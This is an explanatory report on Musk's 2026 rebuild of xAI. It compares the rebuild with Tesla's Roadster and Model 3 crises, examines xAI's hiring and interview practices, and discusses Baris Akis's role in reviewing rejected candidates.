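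This explanation also accounts for the departures better than for the coding gap. xAI began years after OpenAI and Google, so it would have had to catch up whoever ran it. Musk's methods also had some successes, such as the quick construction of Colossus. His emphasis on speed may have hurt the product, though. He told staff in February that "if you are moving faster, you will be the leader", but Field's first source said that xAI was already "iterating really fast" and still had nothing its competitors lacked.

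## Had the same thing happened at Tesla?

Tesla rebuilt its first car, an electric sports car called the Roadster, and much of the company between 2007 and 2009, so Musk's remark that the "same thing happened with Tesla" has a real basis. He didn't say which episode he meant, but the Roadster is the best candidate because he had long described its troubles in almost the same words. "We had to basically rebuild the company," he said in a 2009 interview, according to NBC Bay Area's *Tesla Owners Fight Over “Founder” Label*. The other candidate is the Model 3, a cheaper sedan that Tesla struggled to mass-produce in 2017 and 2018.

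### The plan for the Roadster

Martin Eberhard, an engineer who had sold an electronic-book company, founded Tesla in July 2003 with his business partner Marc Tarpenning. Copeland (2008), in *Tesla's wild ride*, describes a plan that looked cheap and quick. Tesla would license an electric drivetrain from AC Propulsion, a small California firm that had built a very fast prototype called the tzero. Lotus, the British sports car maker, would build the cars, basing them on its $45,000 Elise, so Tesla would not need a factory.

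Musk agreed to invest after a two-hour meeting in February 2004. By his own account in Autoblog (2009), he put in $6.35 million of the first $6.5 million. He made himself chairman, which gave him the final say over decisions. Eberhard was chief executive.

Both halves of the plan failed. *Elon Musk Confessions* (Fehrenbacher, 2016) reports what Musk and JB Straubel, Tesla's chief technology officer, told shareholders years later. AC Propulsion's motor controls were analogue, so Tesla's engineers had to write new code for a digital system. AC Propulsion's air-cooled battery pack ran too hot. The pack was also too big for the Lotus Elise, so Tesla stretched the body, and the car's air conditioning relied on the petrol engine Tesla had taken out. These changes invalidated the crash tests Lotus had already passed, which had been one of the main reasons for starting with an existing car.

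Tesla ended up using 6% to 7% of the original technology. Musk compared the process to renovating a house until only one basement wall is left. According to Digital Trends, he said designing the car from scratch would have been much cheaper.

The batteries also had problems. Tesla's supplier in Thailand, a barbecue maker, worked in a building left largely open because of the heat. This was fine for making barbecues but disastrous for battery packs, as Fortune (2024) recounts in a book extract. Tesla moved the work to California in 2008.

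### What it cost

Eberhard's 2004 business plan estimated that the Roadster would cost $25 million to develop. Musk put the actual cost at more than $140 million, in a blog post quoted in The Register's *Elon Musk hits out at co-founder's Tesla Roadster allegations* (2009). He was responding to a lawsuit from Eberhard and had good reason to make the overrun look bad, but the accounts support him. Tesla Motors' *Registration Statement on Form S-1* (2010) lists $153 million in research and development spending from 2004 to 2008, some of it presumably on other products. Tesla had spent nearly $37 million by the end of 2006, about 50% more than the plan's estimate, before anyone tried to rebuild anything.

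The cost of making each car was a more urgent problem. In April 2007 Tesla told investors that each one would cost $65,000 to make. Two months later, an analysis by one of Tesla's backers put the average at well over $100,000 for the first 50 cars. When Eberhard heard this at a staff meeting, he told the head of manufacturing, "If this is true, you and I are both fired." Musk later wrote that parts and materials alone had cost $140,000 per car when Eberhard was asked to step down. Tesla was selling the car for $92,000, so at that cost it would have lost at least $48,000 on each one.

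| | Planned | Actual | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development cost | $25 million | More than $140 million | The Register |
| Cost of making one car | $65,000 | $140,000 for parts and materials in 2007, according to Musk | Copeland; The Register |
| Start of production | 27 August 2007 | March 2008 | Copeland |

By June 2009 Tesla had cut the cost of materials to $80,000 per car, according to Greentech Media's *Tesla’s Elon Musk Rebuts Claims by Martin Eberhard*.

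Musk also wrote that Tesla "essentially had to spend the development money twice", because almost every major system needed a redesign, new tooling or a new supplier after Eberhard stepped down. Tesla's accounts make that plausible. The company spent about $78 million on research and development before the board removed Eberhard in August 2007, and about $75 million from then until the end of 2008, assuming even spending through 2007. This doesn't prove that the second sum paid for redoing earlier work, since some of it would have gone on finishing the car anyway.

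### Eberhard's version

Eberhard blamed Musk for much of the overrun, and Copeland's account partly supports him. Musk had the engineers lower the Elise's doorsill by two inches, which lost much of the saving from using a crash-tested chassis. He also insisted on carbon fibre body panels instead of fibreglass, and on custom seats, new headlights and electronic door latches. "All the nicer, cooler, faster stuff increased risk," Eberhard said. Musk conceded that "those things cost money" but argued that a $100,000 car couldn't look bad.

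They also disagreed about the transmission. The Roadster accelerated very quickly, but reaching the promised 125 miles per hour required either a stronger drivetrain or a second gear. Nobody had a gearbox that could handle a drop from 13,000 to 7,000 revolutions per minute at each change and last more than a few thousand miles. Eberhard was inclined to sell the car with one gear and a top speed of 110. Musk looked for a two-speed gearbox instead, but the suppliers Xtrac and then Magna failed to make one work. Tesla eventually returned to a single gear and got more power out of the motor and electronics. The first 40 cars went into production with transmissions that Tesla would have to replace.

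Eberhard was therefore right about the single gear, though the improved version was closer to what Musk wanted. Neither man had a good answer on costs. Eberhard said he had spent months asking the board to let him hire a chief financial officer and a chief operating officer. One director, Laurie Yoler, said Eberhard could have hired anyone he liked but was waiting for Musk's approval, which never came.

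Musk's explanation changed over time. In 2009, with the lawsuit under way, he said that Eberhard "did a lot of things that were to the detriment of Tesla". Squatriglia (2009), in *Tesla's Founder Sues Tesla's CEO*, reports Eberhard's opposite claim, that Musk had damaged the company's finances and was trying to "rewrite history". By 2016 Musk was telling shareholders that the whole team had been "completely clueless". The later version is more believable because it fits the technical evidence and he had less to gain from it.

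### Four chief executives in fourteen months

The board removed Eberhard as chief executive in August 2007. His interim successor, Michael Marks, had run the electronics manufacturer Flextronics. Marks drew up a list of about a dozen problems that could each delay the Roadster, with the battery pack, its cooling and the transmission at the top. He ordered a delay of at least six months and postponed everything that didn't help get the car out, including a planned factory in Albuquerque.

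Eberhard left in December, when Musk had him removed from the board. Over the next month Tesla dismissed about 10% of its employees, most of them considered loyal to Eberhard. Eberhard called it the "Stealth Bloodbath" on his blog, while Nancy Pfund, a board observer, said the company simply had to spend less. Ze'ev Drori, a veteran Silicon Valley manager, had already taken over from Marks. Production began in March 2008, after Straubel took a car apart on the shop floor to find savings in every bracket and circuit board.

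Musk replaced Drori on 15 October 2008. He announced layoffs and delayed the next car, the Model S, by six months, according to *Tesla's wild ride continues* (Copeland, 2008). Tesla also closed two offices. It then had 250 employees and had delivered 27 cars, Scientific American's *Tesla Motors sputters as Big Three get jump-start* reports. Tesla blamed the credit crisis for the cuts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Credit gridlock prompts Tesla to delay next model, cut workers* (2008). The crisis had made it very hard to raise money, so the October layoffs are poor evidence of how badly the company had been built.

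The repairs were well advanced by then. Musk deserves credit for keeping Tesla in business with his own money, and as chairman he had spent two or three days a week at headquarters. But Marks set the priorities, Straubel's engineers did much of the work, and the Roadster went into production seven months before Musk became chief executive.

Tesla survived narrowly. When its board approved $40 million in emergency financing, Musk said in a Tesla statement that this was "significantly more than we need". CleanTechnica's *Tesla's Wild Ride* (2020) reproduces a 2020 post in which he recalled that the round had closed at 6 p.m. on Christmas Eve 2008, with the company three days from bankruptcy. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and Musk evidently made the company sound safer during the crisis than he later thought it had been. That is a reason to be careful with his forecasts about xAI too.

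In January 2009 Musk wrote to customers that Tesla had re-engineered the entire drivetrain and replaced the body supplier. The Truth About Cars' *Tesla to Angry Customers* (2009) quotes the letter, in which he also wrote that experienced executives now ran "everything from design to engineering to production to finance". He was defending a price increase, so he had an interest in stressing how much Tesla had redone. Still, the letter is the closest match to his description of xAI because it covers both the product and the people.

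The rebuild took about two years to pay off. In the first nine months of 2009, Tesla's revenue exceeded the cost of what it sold by $7.8 million. But $7.6 million of that revenue came from selling another carmaker emission credits that cost Tesla almost nothing to produce, so the cars roughly broke even. That fits Musk's later statement that Tesla didn't make a positive gross margin on the Roadster until the end of 2009.

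### The Model 3

The second possible episode is better known. Musk had aimed to build 5,000 Model 3s a week by the end of 2017, but Tesla made only about 2,400 in the entire fourth quarter. It had filled its factory with robots and conveyor belts that didn't work well together. In April 2018 Musk wrote on Twitter that "excessive automation at Tesla was a mistake" and added, "To be precise, my mistake."

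Tesla tore out an elaborate conveyor system, gave more work back to people and set up another assembly line under a giant tent. In June 2018 it announced it would cut about 9% of its staff. *6 Things We Just Learned from Tesla’s Shareholder Meeting* (Kelleher, 2018) describes Musk growing emotional in front of shareholders that month, after months of quarrels with analysts over missed production goals. Tesla reached 5,000 cars a week at the end of June, half a year late.

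Musk's admission about the Model 3 was about as blunt as the rebuild post, but the events themselves were less alike. Tesla repaired a production line while keeping the car's design and selling two other models, which people wouldn't normally call rebuilding a company "from the foundations up". Musk also named the error and took the blame for it in 2018, but did neither in 2026.

### How well does the comparison hold?

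The Roadster figures below come mainly from Tesla's *Registration Statement on Form S-1*, and the Model 3 figures from the company's annual report for 2017.

| | Roadster, 2007–09 | Model 3, 2017–18 | xAI, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of company | 4 to 6 years | 14 to 15 years | 3 years |
| Staff | 279 at the end of 2007 | About 37,500 at the end of 2017 | Estimates from about 1,200 to 5,000 |
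| Spending | $153 million on research and development in five years | $3.4 billion of capital spending in 2017 | $7.7 billion of capital spending in three months |
| What changed | Most of the car, many suppliers, top managers | Parts of the assembly line | Teams and their leaders; Musk gave no details |
| Founding engineers | Straubel stayed; Eberhard and Tarpenning left | Straubel stayed | Nine of eleven co-founders had left, and the last two went within weeks |

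Musk's comparison is strongest on management. At Tesla, staff learned that Eberhard's approval wasn't enough. "The question always had to be asked," Tarpenning said, "'What will Elon think of that?'" Former xAI employees described much the same uncertainty about who could make decisions. Tarpenning also anticipated Musk's explanation for the xAI departures, that some people suit only the early stages of a company. Those who run a company of three people, he said, "are not the same people" who run one of 300. He was talking about himself and Eberhard, and his view carries more weight because he had reason to resent that conclusion.

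The parallel also supports Musk's broader point that a bad start need not ruin a company. Tesla based its first car on two false assumptions and was losing money on it, but the company recovered. A company can replace nearly all of a product's technology and still keep what it learned from the first attempt.

But Tesla kept Straubel, who had joined in 2004 as the fifth employee and developed the Roadster's battery pack of nearly 7,000 cells, according to Fortune (2026). When Tesla needed to know which parts of the car were too expensive, it could ask him. In 2010, the registration statement still described the company as "highly dependent" on him. xAI had to repair its models without any of its eleven co-founders, although other experienced engineers remained and new people may be less attached to old mistakes.

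Musk's position was different too. At Tesla he could blame the first chief executive, Eberhard, fairly or not, and the rebuild began when the board put an outsider in charge. Musk had run xAI from the start, and its auditors came from his other companies. If the problem lay partly in how he made decisions, replacing the people below him wouldn't fix it. There is some reason to worry about this, since several of his decisions on the Roadster added cost and delay.

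The comparison fails most clearly on competition. Fortune reported in 2008 that rival electric cars would not reach the market until between 2009 and 2013, so Tesla could deliver late and still be early to the market. During its crisis, only about 30 of nearly 1,000 customers asked for their deposits back, and others quickly took their places. The rebuilt Roadster had to work and sell for more than it cost to build. A rebuilt Grok had to match products that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were improving every few months, and programmers can switch coding tools in an afternoon. AI developers can fix their products faster than carmakers can because they don't need new body tooling, but xAI's rivals have the same advantage.

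xAI's capital spending in the first three months of 2026 was about 50 times what Tesla had spent on research and development in five years, so a failed rebuild would be far more expensive. Most of that money went on data centres, though, and a company can use the same chips to train a better model, whereas Tesla had to throw away faulty tooling. xAI also had SpaceX's backing and was nowhere near bankruptcy, so it had more time than Tesla, but perhaps less pressure to drop projects as Marks had done.

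### Does Musk's method usually work?

A broader defence of the rebuild is that Musk often fires the people in charge of a struggling project, and that doing so works. The strongest example is Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. In October 2018 Reuters reported that Musk had flown to its offices near Seattle that June and fired at least seven senior managers because he thought they were moving too slowly. Rajeev Badyal, who led the satellite programme, reportedly wanted several more rounds of test satellites, while Musk wanted simpler ones sooner. Musk brought in managers from SpaceX's headquarters in California. Less than a year after the firings, in May 2019, SpaceX launched its first batch of 60 satellites, and Starlink grew into the world's largest satellite network.

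This resembles xAI in several ways, including the complaint about speed and the managers brought in from Musk's other companies. It also shows that losing experienced leaders to a competitor need not be disastrous. Badyal went on to run Amazon's rival project, but Starlink stayed far ahead. However, the dismissed team had already put two working prototypes into orbit in February 2018, so Musk was speeding up a design that basically worked. SpaceX also launched satellites on its own rockets, an advantage its competitors lacked, and xAI had no comparable advantage in coding.

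The Supercharger case went worse. On 30 April 2024 Musk dismissed almost the whole team of about 500 people who ran Tesla's charging network, including its head, Rebecca Tinucci. The network was widely regarded as the best in the United States, and other carmakers had recently agreed to use it. Landlords and contractors no longer had a contact at Tesla. Within two weeks Musk said that Tesla would spend more than $500 million on expanding the network that year, and Tesla began to rehire some of the team, including Max de Zegher, a senior charging manager. The network kept growing, though somewhat more slowly than in 2023. Tesla avoided a collapse partly by reversing the decision, so the case is hard to count as a success for the method. Musk was also going back to people his company had turned away when he reviewed xAI's rejected candidates.

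Two cases can't establish a success rate, and people are more likely to remember the companies that survived. If Tesla's Christmas Eve financing had fallen through, the Roadster would be an obscure failure from the financial crisis, and Musk couldn't have cited it to encourage recruits in 2026. He told shareholders in 2016 that he had given Tesla a 10% chance when he started. Someone who takes several bets at such odds will probably have some failures. A fair test would list all of Musk's shake-ups before looking at how they turned out.

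Tesla's earlier failed attempts at a turnaround make even its eventual rescue look less like a reliable method. The company replaced its chief executive in August 2007 and again within months, then dismissed about a tenth of its staff. It was still close to bankruptcy a year later. People remember the third change of chief executive because Tesla recovered after it.

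## How did xAI choose whom to hire before March 2026?

xAI left the judging of technical candidates to its own engineers. They read the applications, spoke for about 15 minutes with the people who interested them, and put those who passed through several longer interviews. xAI described this process in its job advertisements. Candidates' accounts suggest that the company often departed from it.

### From application to offer

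Applicants for technical jobs sent a CV and a "statement of exceptional work", presumably an account of the best thing they had done. In an advertisement that was online around March 2026, xAI called this statement "a key deciding factor".

Next came the short call, in which a member of the team asked "some basic questions". Candidates who passed entered the main process. xAI's *Member of Technical Staff, Recommendation Systems* sets out the usual version:

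1. a coding assessment in a language of the candidate's choice;
2. a "systems hands-on", in which the candidate solves a practical problem live;
3. a "project deep-dive", in which the candidate presents past work to a small audience;
4. a "meet and greet" with the wider team.

xAI counted the meet and greet as one of four "technical interviews", but did not explain whether a candidate could fail it. For some jobs it was clearly a test. According to xAI's *Member of Technical Staff, Post-training*, candidates used this meeting to present their best work and their vision for the company.

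xAI aimed to finish the main process within a week. University of Miami's *Get a Job at xAI* (2026), a guide for job seekers, puts the whole process at two to three weeks. Engineers could expect a salary of $180,000 to $440,000, plus shares.

The interviews varied a good deal between jobs:

- In June 2024, xAI gave applicants for a supercomputing job a first interview of 45 minutes to an hour instead of a 15-minute call.
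- In March 2025, xAI required only two technical interviews of backend engineers, who build the software behind a website. One was on coding and the other on designing systems that run across many computers.
- In October 2025, xAI set Macrohard applicants two coding assessments, on algorithmic problems meant to take 40 minutes.
- Around March 2026, the advertisement that stressed the statement of exceptional work listed three technical interviews of 45 minutes each. With the first call, that adds up to two and a half hours.

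The number and format of xAI's interview rounds changed by team and by month, according to Exponent, a company that helps people prepare for interviews. Some variation makes sense because a researcher and a backend engineer need different skills, but xAI's job categories didn't always reflect real differences. The University of Miami guide describes the interviews for the "Exceptional Engineer" job as more rigorous than the standard ones, yet the steps in xAI's *Exceptional Engineer* are almost identical to the usual four.

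### How the process changed

In July 2023 xAI had a one-page website with a sign-up form. According to *What Is xAI?* (Drapkin, 2023), the company told applicants on the form that it could not reply to everyone and would contact them within three weeks if it wanted to know more. At least at first, therefore, xAI normally turned applicants down by not replying.

A year later, xAI was advertising its lack of recruiters as an attraction. "Every application is reviewed directly by a technical member of the team," it told applicants in June 2024. An engineer is more likely than a recruiter to recognise good engineering, but engineers who are racing to release a product have little time to read CVs, arrange interviews and write to the people they reject.

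xAI had recruiters by the autumn of 2025, and on 24 February 2026 it advertised for more. xAI's *Technical Recruiter* (2026) asks for at least five years' experience and promises candidates an "exceptional candidate experience every step of the candidate journey". Musk apologised to rejected candidates 17 days later. Companies use such phrases routinely, so the advertisement doesn't prove that xAI already knew it had treated people badly.

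The new recruiters' duties included "assessment", which xAI had once reserved for engineers. But in mid-2026 xAI still said on its recruiting page, *Careers*, that it "generally" does not use recruiters to assess candidates.

Interviews also moved from video calls towards meetings in person. In its 2024 advertisements, xAI said that all interviews would take place on Google Meet, but in *Member of Technical Staff, Interpretability*, online in January 2026, it said that final interviews would be in person. xAI didn't explain the change, but cheating may have been one reason. In October 2024, co-founder Greg Yang caught a candidate secretly using Anthropic's Claude during an interview. Royle (2024) reports in *Elon Musk’s xAI cofounder calls out cheating interviewee* that Yang "wasn't even mad" and asked the candidate to explain the tricks, which included looking up interview questions that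 earlier candidates had leaked online.

### The Talent Engineering unit

In October 2025 xAI advertised for people to join Talent Engineering, the then-new team Akis worked on. xAI's *Talent Engineer* (2025) describes the team as "a small, elite unit reporting directly to Elon". The team was meant to work with xAI's engineers and ordinary recruiters to find new ways of hiring exceptional people quickly.

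The advertisement asked for someone who believed that assembling a strong team "is an engineering problem". The ideal candidate was a "nerdy engineer at heart" but was considered a "people person" by friends, and had built things since childhood. They didn't need to write code every day, but had to understand technical ideas well enough to judge other engineers. Pay ranged from $120,000 to $240,000 plus shares. The top of that range was a little above what xAI offered recruiters and far below the $440,000 it offered engineers.

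For each vacancy, a talent engineer would first ask who "the absolute best people in the world" for the job were, then devise a way to reach them and do the hiring personally. xAI suggested referrals, events, competitions and online communities, because the best people rarely turn up through LinkedIn alone.

All of these methods are for finding people xAI had not yet met. The advertisement doesn't mention going back to past applicants, which would have been cheaper, or checking whether the interviews worked, where an engineer's habits might have helped most.

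### What Musk looked for

Musk described his own approach to hiring in a podcast interview in February 2026, a month before the apology. He advised interviewers not to look at the résumé and to "just believe your interaction". He said that if a conversation hasn't produced a "wow" after 20 minutes, they should trust the conversation over an impressive résumé. *‘Don’t look at the résumé’* (Munis, 2026) reports that he also asks his staff for bullet points on a candidate's "evidence of exceptional ability".

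xAI's process reflected parts of this. The statement of exceptional work resembles Musk's bullet points, and the first call was even shorter than his 20 minutes. But xAI's engineers read the CV before they spoke to anyone, so a candidate with an unimpressive one might never get the chance to produce a "wow". Musk admitted that he didn't always follow the advice himself. He called it something he tells himself "aspirationally", and said he had wrongly assumed that people hired from Google or Apple would succeed immediately. He did not name xAI, but it had recruited much of its founding team from Google.

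Musk also said that he had once given too little weight to "goodness of heart". Business Chief's *Inside CEO Elon Musk’s New Elite Unit of Talent at xAI* quotes a similar remark, that he had valued talent too much and personality too little. It dates the remark to the South by Southwest festival in November 2025, which must be wrong because the festival takes place in March. xAI's interviews hardly tested for character. The University of Miami guide reports no behavioural round, in which candidates describe how they have dealt with colleagues and setbacks.

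Musk wanted people with a certain outlook as well as ability. In May 2024, the day after xAI raised $6 billion, he invited people to join if they believed in pursuing the truth "without regard to popularity or political correctness". Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk is recruiting xAI staffers who are ‘without regard to popularity*, took this to mean that people who disagreed with Musk's politics need not apply. That goes further than the post, which didn't mention party or policy, and there is no evidence that interviewers asked about either. Still, some engineers probably read it as Hetzner did and never applied, so no review of xAI's records could find them.

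### What candidates reported

The following are individual accounts, and nobody outside the sites that published them appears to have checked them. Several are anonymous, and rejected candidates have more reason to complain.

Exponent's *Member of Technical Staff Interview Experience* gives an entry-level candidate's account of interviewing at xAI. After a short call with a recruiter, xAI set a four-hour task that was more like building a quick product with AI than a normal coding test. It then moved the final interview to a hackathon at its office, where the candidate started at 1 a.m. and had to make sense of a large piece of unfamiliar code. xAI rejected the candidate after a four-week process.

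Another applicant, quoted in Exponent's *Software Engineer Interview Experience*, asked an interviewer what a program's inputs and outputs were supposed to be. The interviewer kept answering "go through the code". The applicant wrote no code, and xAI cancelled the next round.

Exponent's *Senior Software Engineer, Safety Interview Experience* describes a third candidate who applied for one job but interviewed for another because an engineer redirected them after a quick call. They found the questions practical but the process "pretty ad hoc", and xAI gave them almost no help preparing.

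One candidate from December 2025 called the interviews "clear and well structured" in Glassdoor's *xAI Software Engineer Interview Questions*. The candidate was asked to design a filesystem, the software that organises files on a computer, and thought the exercise was fair. This account is more positive than the others, which fits Exponent's report that the process varied by team and month.

xAI's rules on AI tools were inconsistent too. For new graduates, Exponent reports, the company encouraged them in a four-hour task done at home and banned them in the coding interview at its office. There is a case for doing both. The first test measures what someone can build with modern tools, and the second whether they understand the result. But a candidate who builds excellent software with AI could fail the second test for lack of practice at working without it.

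Other companies were changing their interviews for this reason. Meta planned to let some candidates use an AI assistant, according to 404 Media's *Meta Is Going to Let Job Candidates Use AI During Coding Tests*. In *Yes, You Can Use AI in Our Interviews*, the design software company Canva wrote that it expects many engineering candidates to use such tools because almost half of its frontend and backend engineers use them daily. xAI had a similar reason to reconsider, since Bloomberg found in April 2026 that some xAI staff were coding with Claude, the tool Yang had caught a candidate using.

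### Second chances before the apology

xAI was already going back to people it had passed over, at least occasionally. A software engineer describes one case in a blog post, flyingsky (2025), in *xAI Interview 2025*. A first xAI employee asked about React, a common toolkit for building web pages that the engineer hadn't used for some time, and rejected them after 15 minutes. Later a young manager at xAI found the same engineer on LinkedIn and invited them to interviews at the office. They had completed three longer interviews by the time they wrote the post, and were waiting for a decision. "You never know why you're rejected or accepted," they wrote of the first call.

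The manager may not have known about the earlier rejection, in which case this was luck. In *Rejecting an xAI Interview*, Andy Trattner describes a more deliberate search. He applied to xAI and heard nothing. Months later, in autumn 2025, a recruiter assembling a new team searched xAI's résumé database, found his and asked to speak to him the same day. So xAI had kept the applications of people it never answered, and could search them, well before Musk announced the review.

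Such a search can also turn up candidates who were not committed to joining, such as Trattner. He had already decided on a different career, and wrote that he "deceived" himself and the recruiter to reach the next stage. He withdrew when he opened the four-hour programming task.

Ethan He, an engineer who joined xAI in mid-2025, is an example of how much one good hire could contribute. He had helped build Cosmos, a large video model, at the chipmaker Nvidia, and wanted more computing power. In an interview in Latent Space's *Why Video Agent models are next*, he recalled that xAI had no video model, data or training software when he arrived. He and a few other engineers released the first version of Grok Imagine three months later. Cosmos had taken about a year, and he credited the faster pace partly to his experience building it, and also to strong colleagues and xAI's computing systems.

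Years before xAI hired him, every top doctoral programme he applied to turned him down, although he was already the first author of several papers at leading conferences. Hiring him didn't solve xAI's problem for long, because he had left by June 2026. He left because he wanted to do research on language models that he couldn't do there and because the company's priorities changed quickly.

### Which mistakes could old records correct?

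Poor administration is the easiest fault to fix. If xAI ignored a strong application or cancelled an interview for reasons unrelated to the candidate, a reviewer can find the file and contact them. The University of Miami guide says xAI sometimes explained rejections as a change in priorities. Those candidates are worth contacting again because the company may never have doubted their ability. The review can help applicants who never got an interview only if Musk and Akis searched rejected applications too, as Fortune took Musk to mean.

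Old records are much less useful when the test measured the wrong thing. Musk can learn little from a low score on a 40-minute puzzle except that the candidate did badly on it. He would need other evidence, such as the candidate's statement of exceptional work, the product they built in a four-hour task, or what they had achieved since. Otherwise xAI would have to interview them again with a better test.

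Inconsistent standards fall somewhere in between. A reviewer who compares many candidates for similar jobs can notice that one team rejected people whom another would have hired, as may have happened to flyingsky, but only if the interviewers wrote down what they saw. Fifteen-minute calls probably left few notes, and Musk's own method adds to the problem. If an interviewer waits for a "wow" and records that it never came, a reviewer can't tell from that whether the candidate was weak or the interviewer was hard to impress.

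## Who is Baris Akis, and what came of the review?

Baris Akis is a venture capital investor who has spent his career advising and recruiting software engineers. He had already helped Musk find staff for a US government project. The results of the two men's review of xAI's interview records are unknown. As of early December 2026, almost nine months after Musk announced the review, neither man appears to have said how many people they contacted, and no candidate appears to have reported getting an interview or a job through it.

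### An investor who recruits

Akis grew up in Istanbul and studied computer science at Stanford University, where he started and sold a business that automated web development. He also spent much of his time there talking to hundreds of other students about their careers. Those conversations gave him the idea for Human Capital, according to a biography that was on the firm's website around 2020. He founded the firm with Armaan Ali, who had also been at Stanford and is its chief executive. Akis is the firm's president.

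Human Capital is a venture capital firm that does an unusual amount of recruiting for the young companies it invests in. Around 2020 it had a network of more than 5,000 members, and its staff got to know promising engineers at university and matched them with employers. According to *Armaan Ali*, a short Milken Institute profile, the firm has the largest recruiting operation in venture capital and helps, at no charge, some of its portfolio companies hire more than 1,000 people a year.

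Profiles like this usually come from the person they describe, so "largest" is probably the firm's own claim. But recruiting is clearly a big part of the business. Of the 39 people on Human Capital's team page in early December 2026, 13 had "talent" in their job titles and only two had "investment", though the partners presumably invest too.

The firm now manages about $4.4 billion, according to Altss' directory entry *Human Capital*. That figure is a regulatory measure that includes money investors have promised but not yet paid in. The firm's investments include the military technology company Anduril and the software company Airtable.

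According to Human Capital's old biography of him, Akis personally guided more than 500 software engineers through "critical career decisions and negotiations". Nobody outside the firm seems to have checked the number. If it is roughly right, he knew a great deal about why engineers accept or refuse offers, which would help him persuade people to reconsider a company that had rejected them. It is less clear how well this prepared him to judge AI researchers, whose work can be hard to assess even for others in their field.

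### Finding staff for DOGE

It isn't clear when Akis began working with Musk. In early 2025, Musk was running the Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, a cost-cutting project in Donald Trump's second administration. Akis was a fairly new member of Musk's circle at the time, but WIRED called him a "longtime Musk associate" later that year.

Musk wanted to hire Akis at DOGE. US law generally bars noncitizens from federal employment, and Akis was a Turkish-born permanent resident, so Musk asked for an exception. Trump's advisers gave him "an unequivocal no", according to two people familiar with the decision cited in The Atlantic's *Trump Advisers Stopped Musk From Hiring a Noncitizen at DOGE*. The administration was prioritizing deportations at the time, and The Independent's *Musk wanted to hire a non-citizen to work at DOGE* quotes one source as saying the appointment could "send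 a confusing message".

Akis seems to have recruited for DOGE anyway. Sahil Lavingia, whom DOGE sent to the Department of Veterans Affairs and later fired, told WIRED that Akis had helped bring him in. Akis messaged him about the assignment and put him in touch with the team's leader there. Antonio Gracias, an investor and Musk ally who worked with DOGE, said on a podcast that "Baris and Emily do the recruiting". Their agreement is fairly strong evidence because Lavingia and Gracias had very different relationships with DOGE.

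Lavingia also said that Akis was one of three men who appeared to be in charge at a meeting with Musk in late March 2025. This is one person's impression of one meeting, and it doesn't establish that Akis had any formal authority.

His involvement is compatible with the White House's refusal, which concerned a government job. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Inside Elon Musk's plan for DOGE to slash government costs* (January 2025) described a group of unpaid billionaires and technology executives preparing to take "unofficial positions". Akis may have helped on similar terms. He does not appear to have given his own account of what he did.

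### What was his job at xAI?

Neither Musk nor xAI seems to have published a formal title for Akis, so the best available description is Business Insider's, that he worked on the Talent Engineering team. VC Beast, an investor directory, also gives him an "active Talent Engineering role at xAI", but directories often copy from profiles and each other, so its listing is weak confirmation.

The team reported directly to Musk, which may explain why some journalists overstated Akis's role, calling him head of HR or operations chief. There is no evidence that he led Talent Engineering, and it isn't known whether he was an employee or an outside adviser.

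His start date is not public. He must have started by March 2026, and he could have joined around October 2025, when xAI was advertising jobs on the new team.

It is just as uncertain whether he still works at Musk's company. Human Capital continued to list him as president in December 2026, but he evidently held both roles in March, so the listing doesn't show that he had left. There seems to be no announcement that he was leaving.

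### Did he have a conflict of interest?

Akis's two roles created a potential conflict of interest. He could recruit a talented engineer whom xAI had rejected to work there after all, but Human Capital could benefit if that engineer instead joined a company it partly owned or started one it could invest in. VC Beast describes his relationships with engineers as "the foundation for deal flow", meaning that he found investments through them.

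This makes access to xAI's interview records valuable. An investor could learn from them who had applied, what those people had built and what xAI's engineers thought of them. Akis could in principle have passed the names of the best candidates to Human Capital, and a candidate who then heard from one of its companies could not have known why.

The conflict could also work against candidates who already had good jobs. If xAI had wrongly rejected an engineer who now worked at Anduril, for example, Akis should have wanted to recruit her, but as an investor he had a reason to leave her there.

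His work as a career adviser adds another difficulty, because an engineer might have relied on him for impartial help in negotiating with employers and then found him recruiting for one of them. That matters less if he made his role clear, and he advised most of the 500 engineers in his biography years before xAI existed.

Some legal protections apply, but they mostly cover people other than the job applicants. Human Capital has registered with the US securities regulator as an investment adviser, so it owes a duty of loyalty to the funds it manages and must tell them about conflicts of interest. It has no equivalent duty to people who apply for jobs at xAI. Human Capital employs three people with compliance in their titles who could have set limits on what Akis did with the records, but whether they did is not public.

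There is also a good case for using someone like Akis, since venture investors routinely help companies hire and their contacts are a large part of what they offer. Musk obviously knew what Akis did for a living, so xAI presumably accepted the risk to its own interests. But the candidates had not accepted any risk to theirs when they gave xAI their details to apply for jobs there.

As a simple safeguard, xAI could have barred Human Capital from approaching anyone in the records for a year or so, unless that person contacted the firm first. xAI may have had such a rule, but it hasn't published one. There is no evidence that Akis misused the records or steered anyone away from xAI. Neither he nor xAI appears to have addressed the question publicly, perhaps because no reporter seems to have asked.

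### What is known of the review

Musk and Akis do not appear to have said whether they searched rejected applications as well as interviews. They may have used Greenhouse, since xAI's advertisement for a technical recruiter lists experience with it among the preferred skills. Greenhouse is an applicant-tracking system, which stores applications, records how far each person got and collects interviewers' ratings and comments. If xAI kept its records there, Musk and Akis could have searched for, say, everyone who reached a final interview for a particular job without opening each file. They could also have included people who never got an interview, because their applications would be in the same system.

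To comply with US export rules, the advertisement also limited applicants to US citizens or nationals, permanent residents, and people with refugee or similar status. Akis would have qualified as a permanent resident. If xAI applied the same rule to engineering jobs, it could not have hired some foreign candidates on temporary visas, however well they had interviewed.

Musk wrote that he and Akis were going through the records, and he named nobody else. If xAI had interviewed 2,000 people, a number chosen only for illustration, spending five minutes on each file would take about 167 hours, or four working weeks. Musk was running several companies and preparing to sell shares in SpaceX, so he may well have read some of the files but probably left most of them to Akis, xAI's recruiters or software. He might then have seen only a shortlist.

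There are no published figures for how many people xAI contacted, interviewed again or hired because of the review. There is also no public list of names, completion date or announcement that the review had stopped. Akis does not appear to have commented publicly on it between March and December 2026.

None of the people xAI is known to have recruited can be credited to the review. Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg, the two leaders from Cursor, had agreed to join before Musk apologised. A recruiter had already found Andy Trattner's old application in autumn 2025. xAI later hired senior people from elsewhere, but there are no reports that it had once turned them down.

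The lack of public reports of hires from the review is weak evidence that it produced little. If there had been many, some would probably have become public, because engineers often announce new jobs on X, as Milich and Ginsberg did, and many news outlets would have wanted to cover a rejected candidate who received an apology and a job from Musk.

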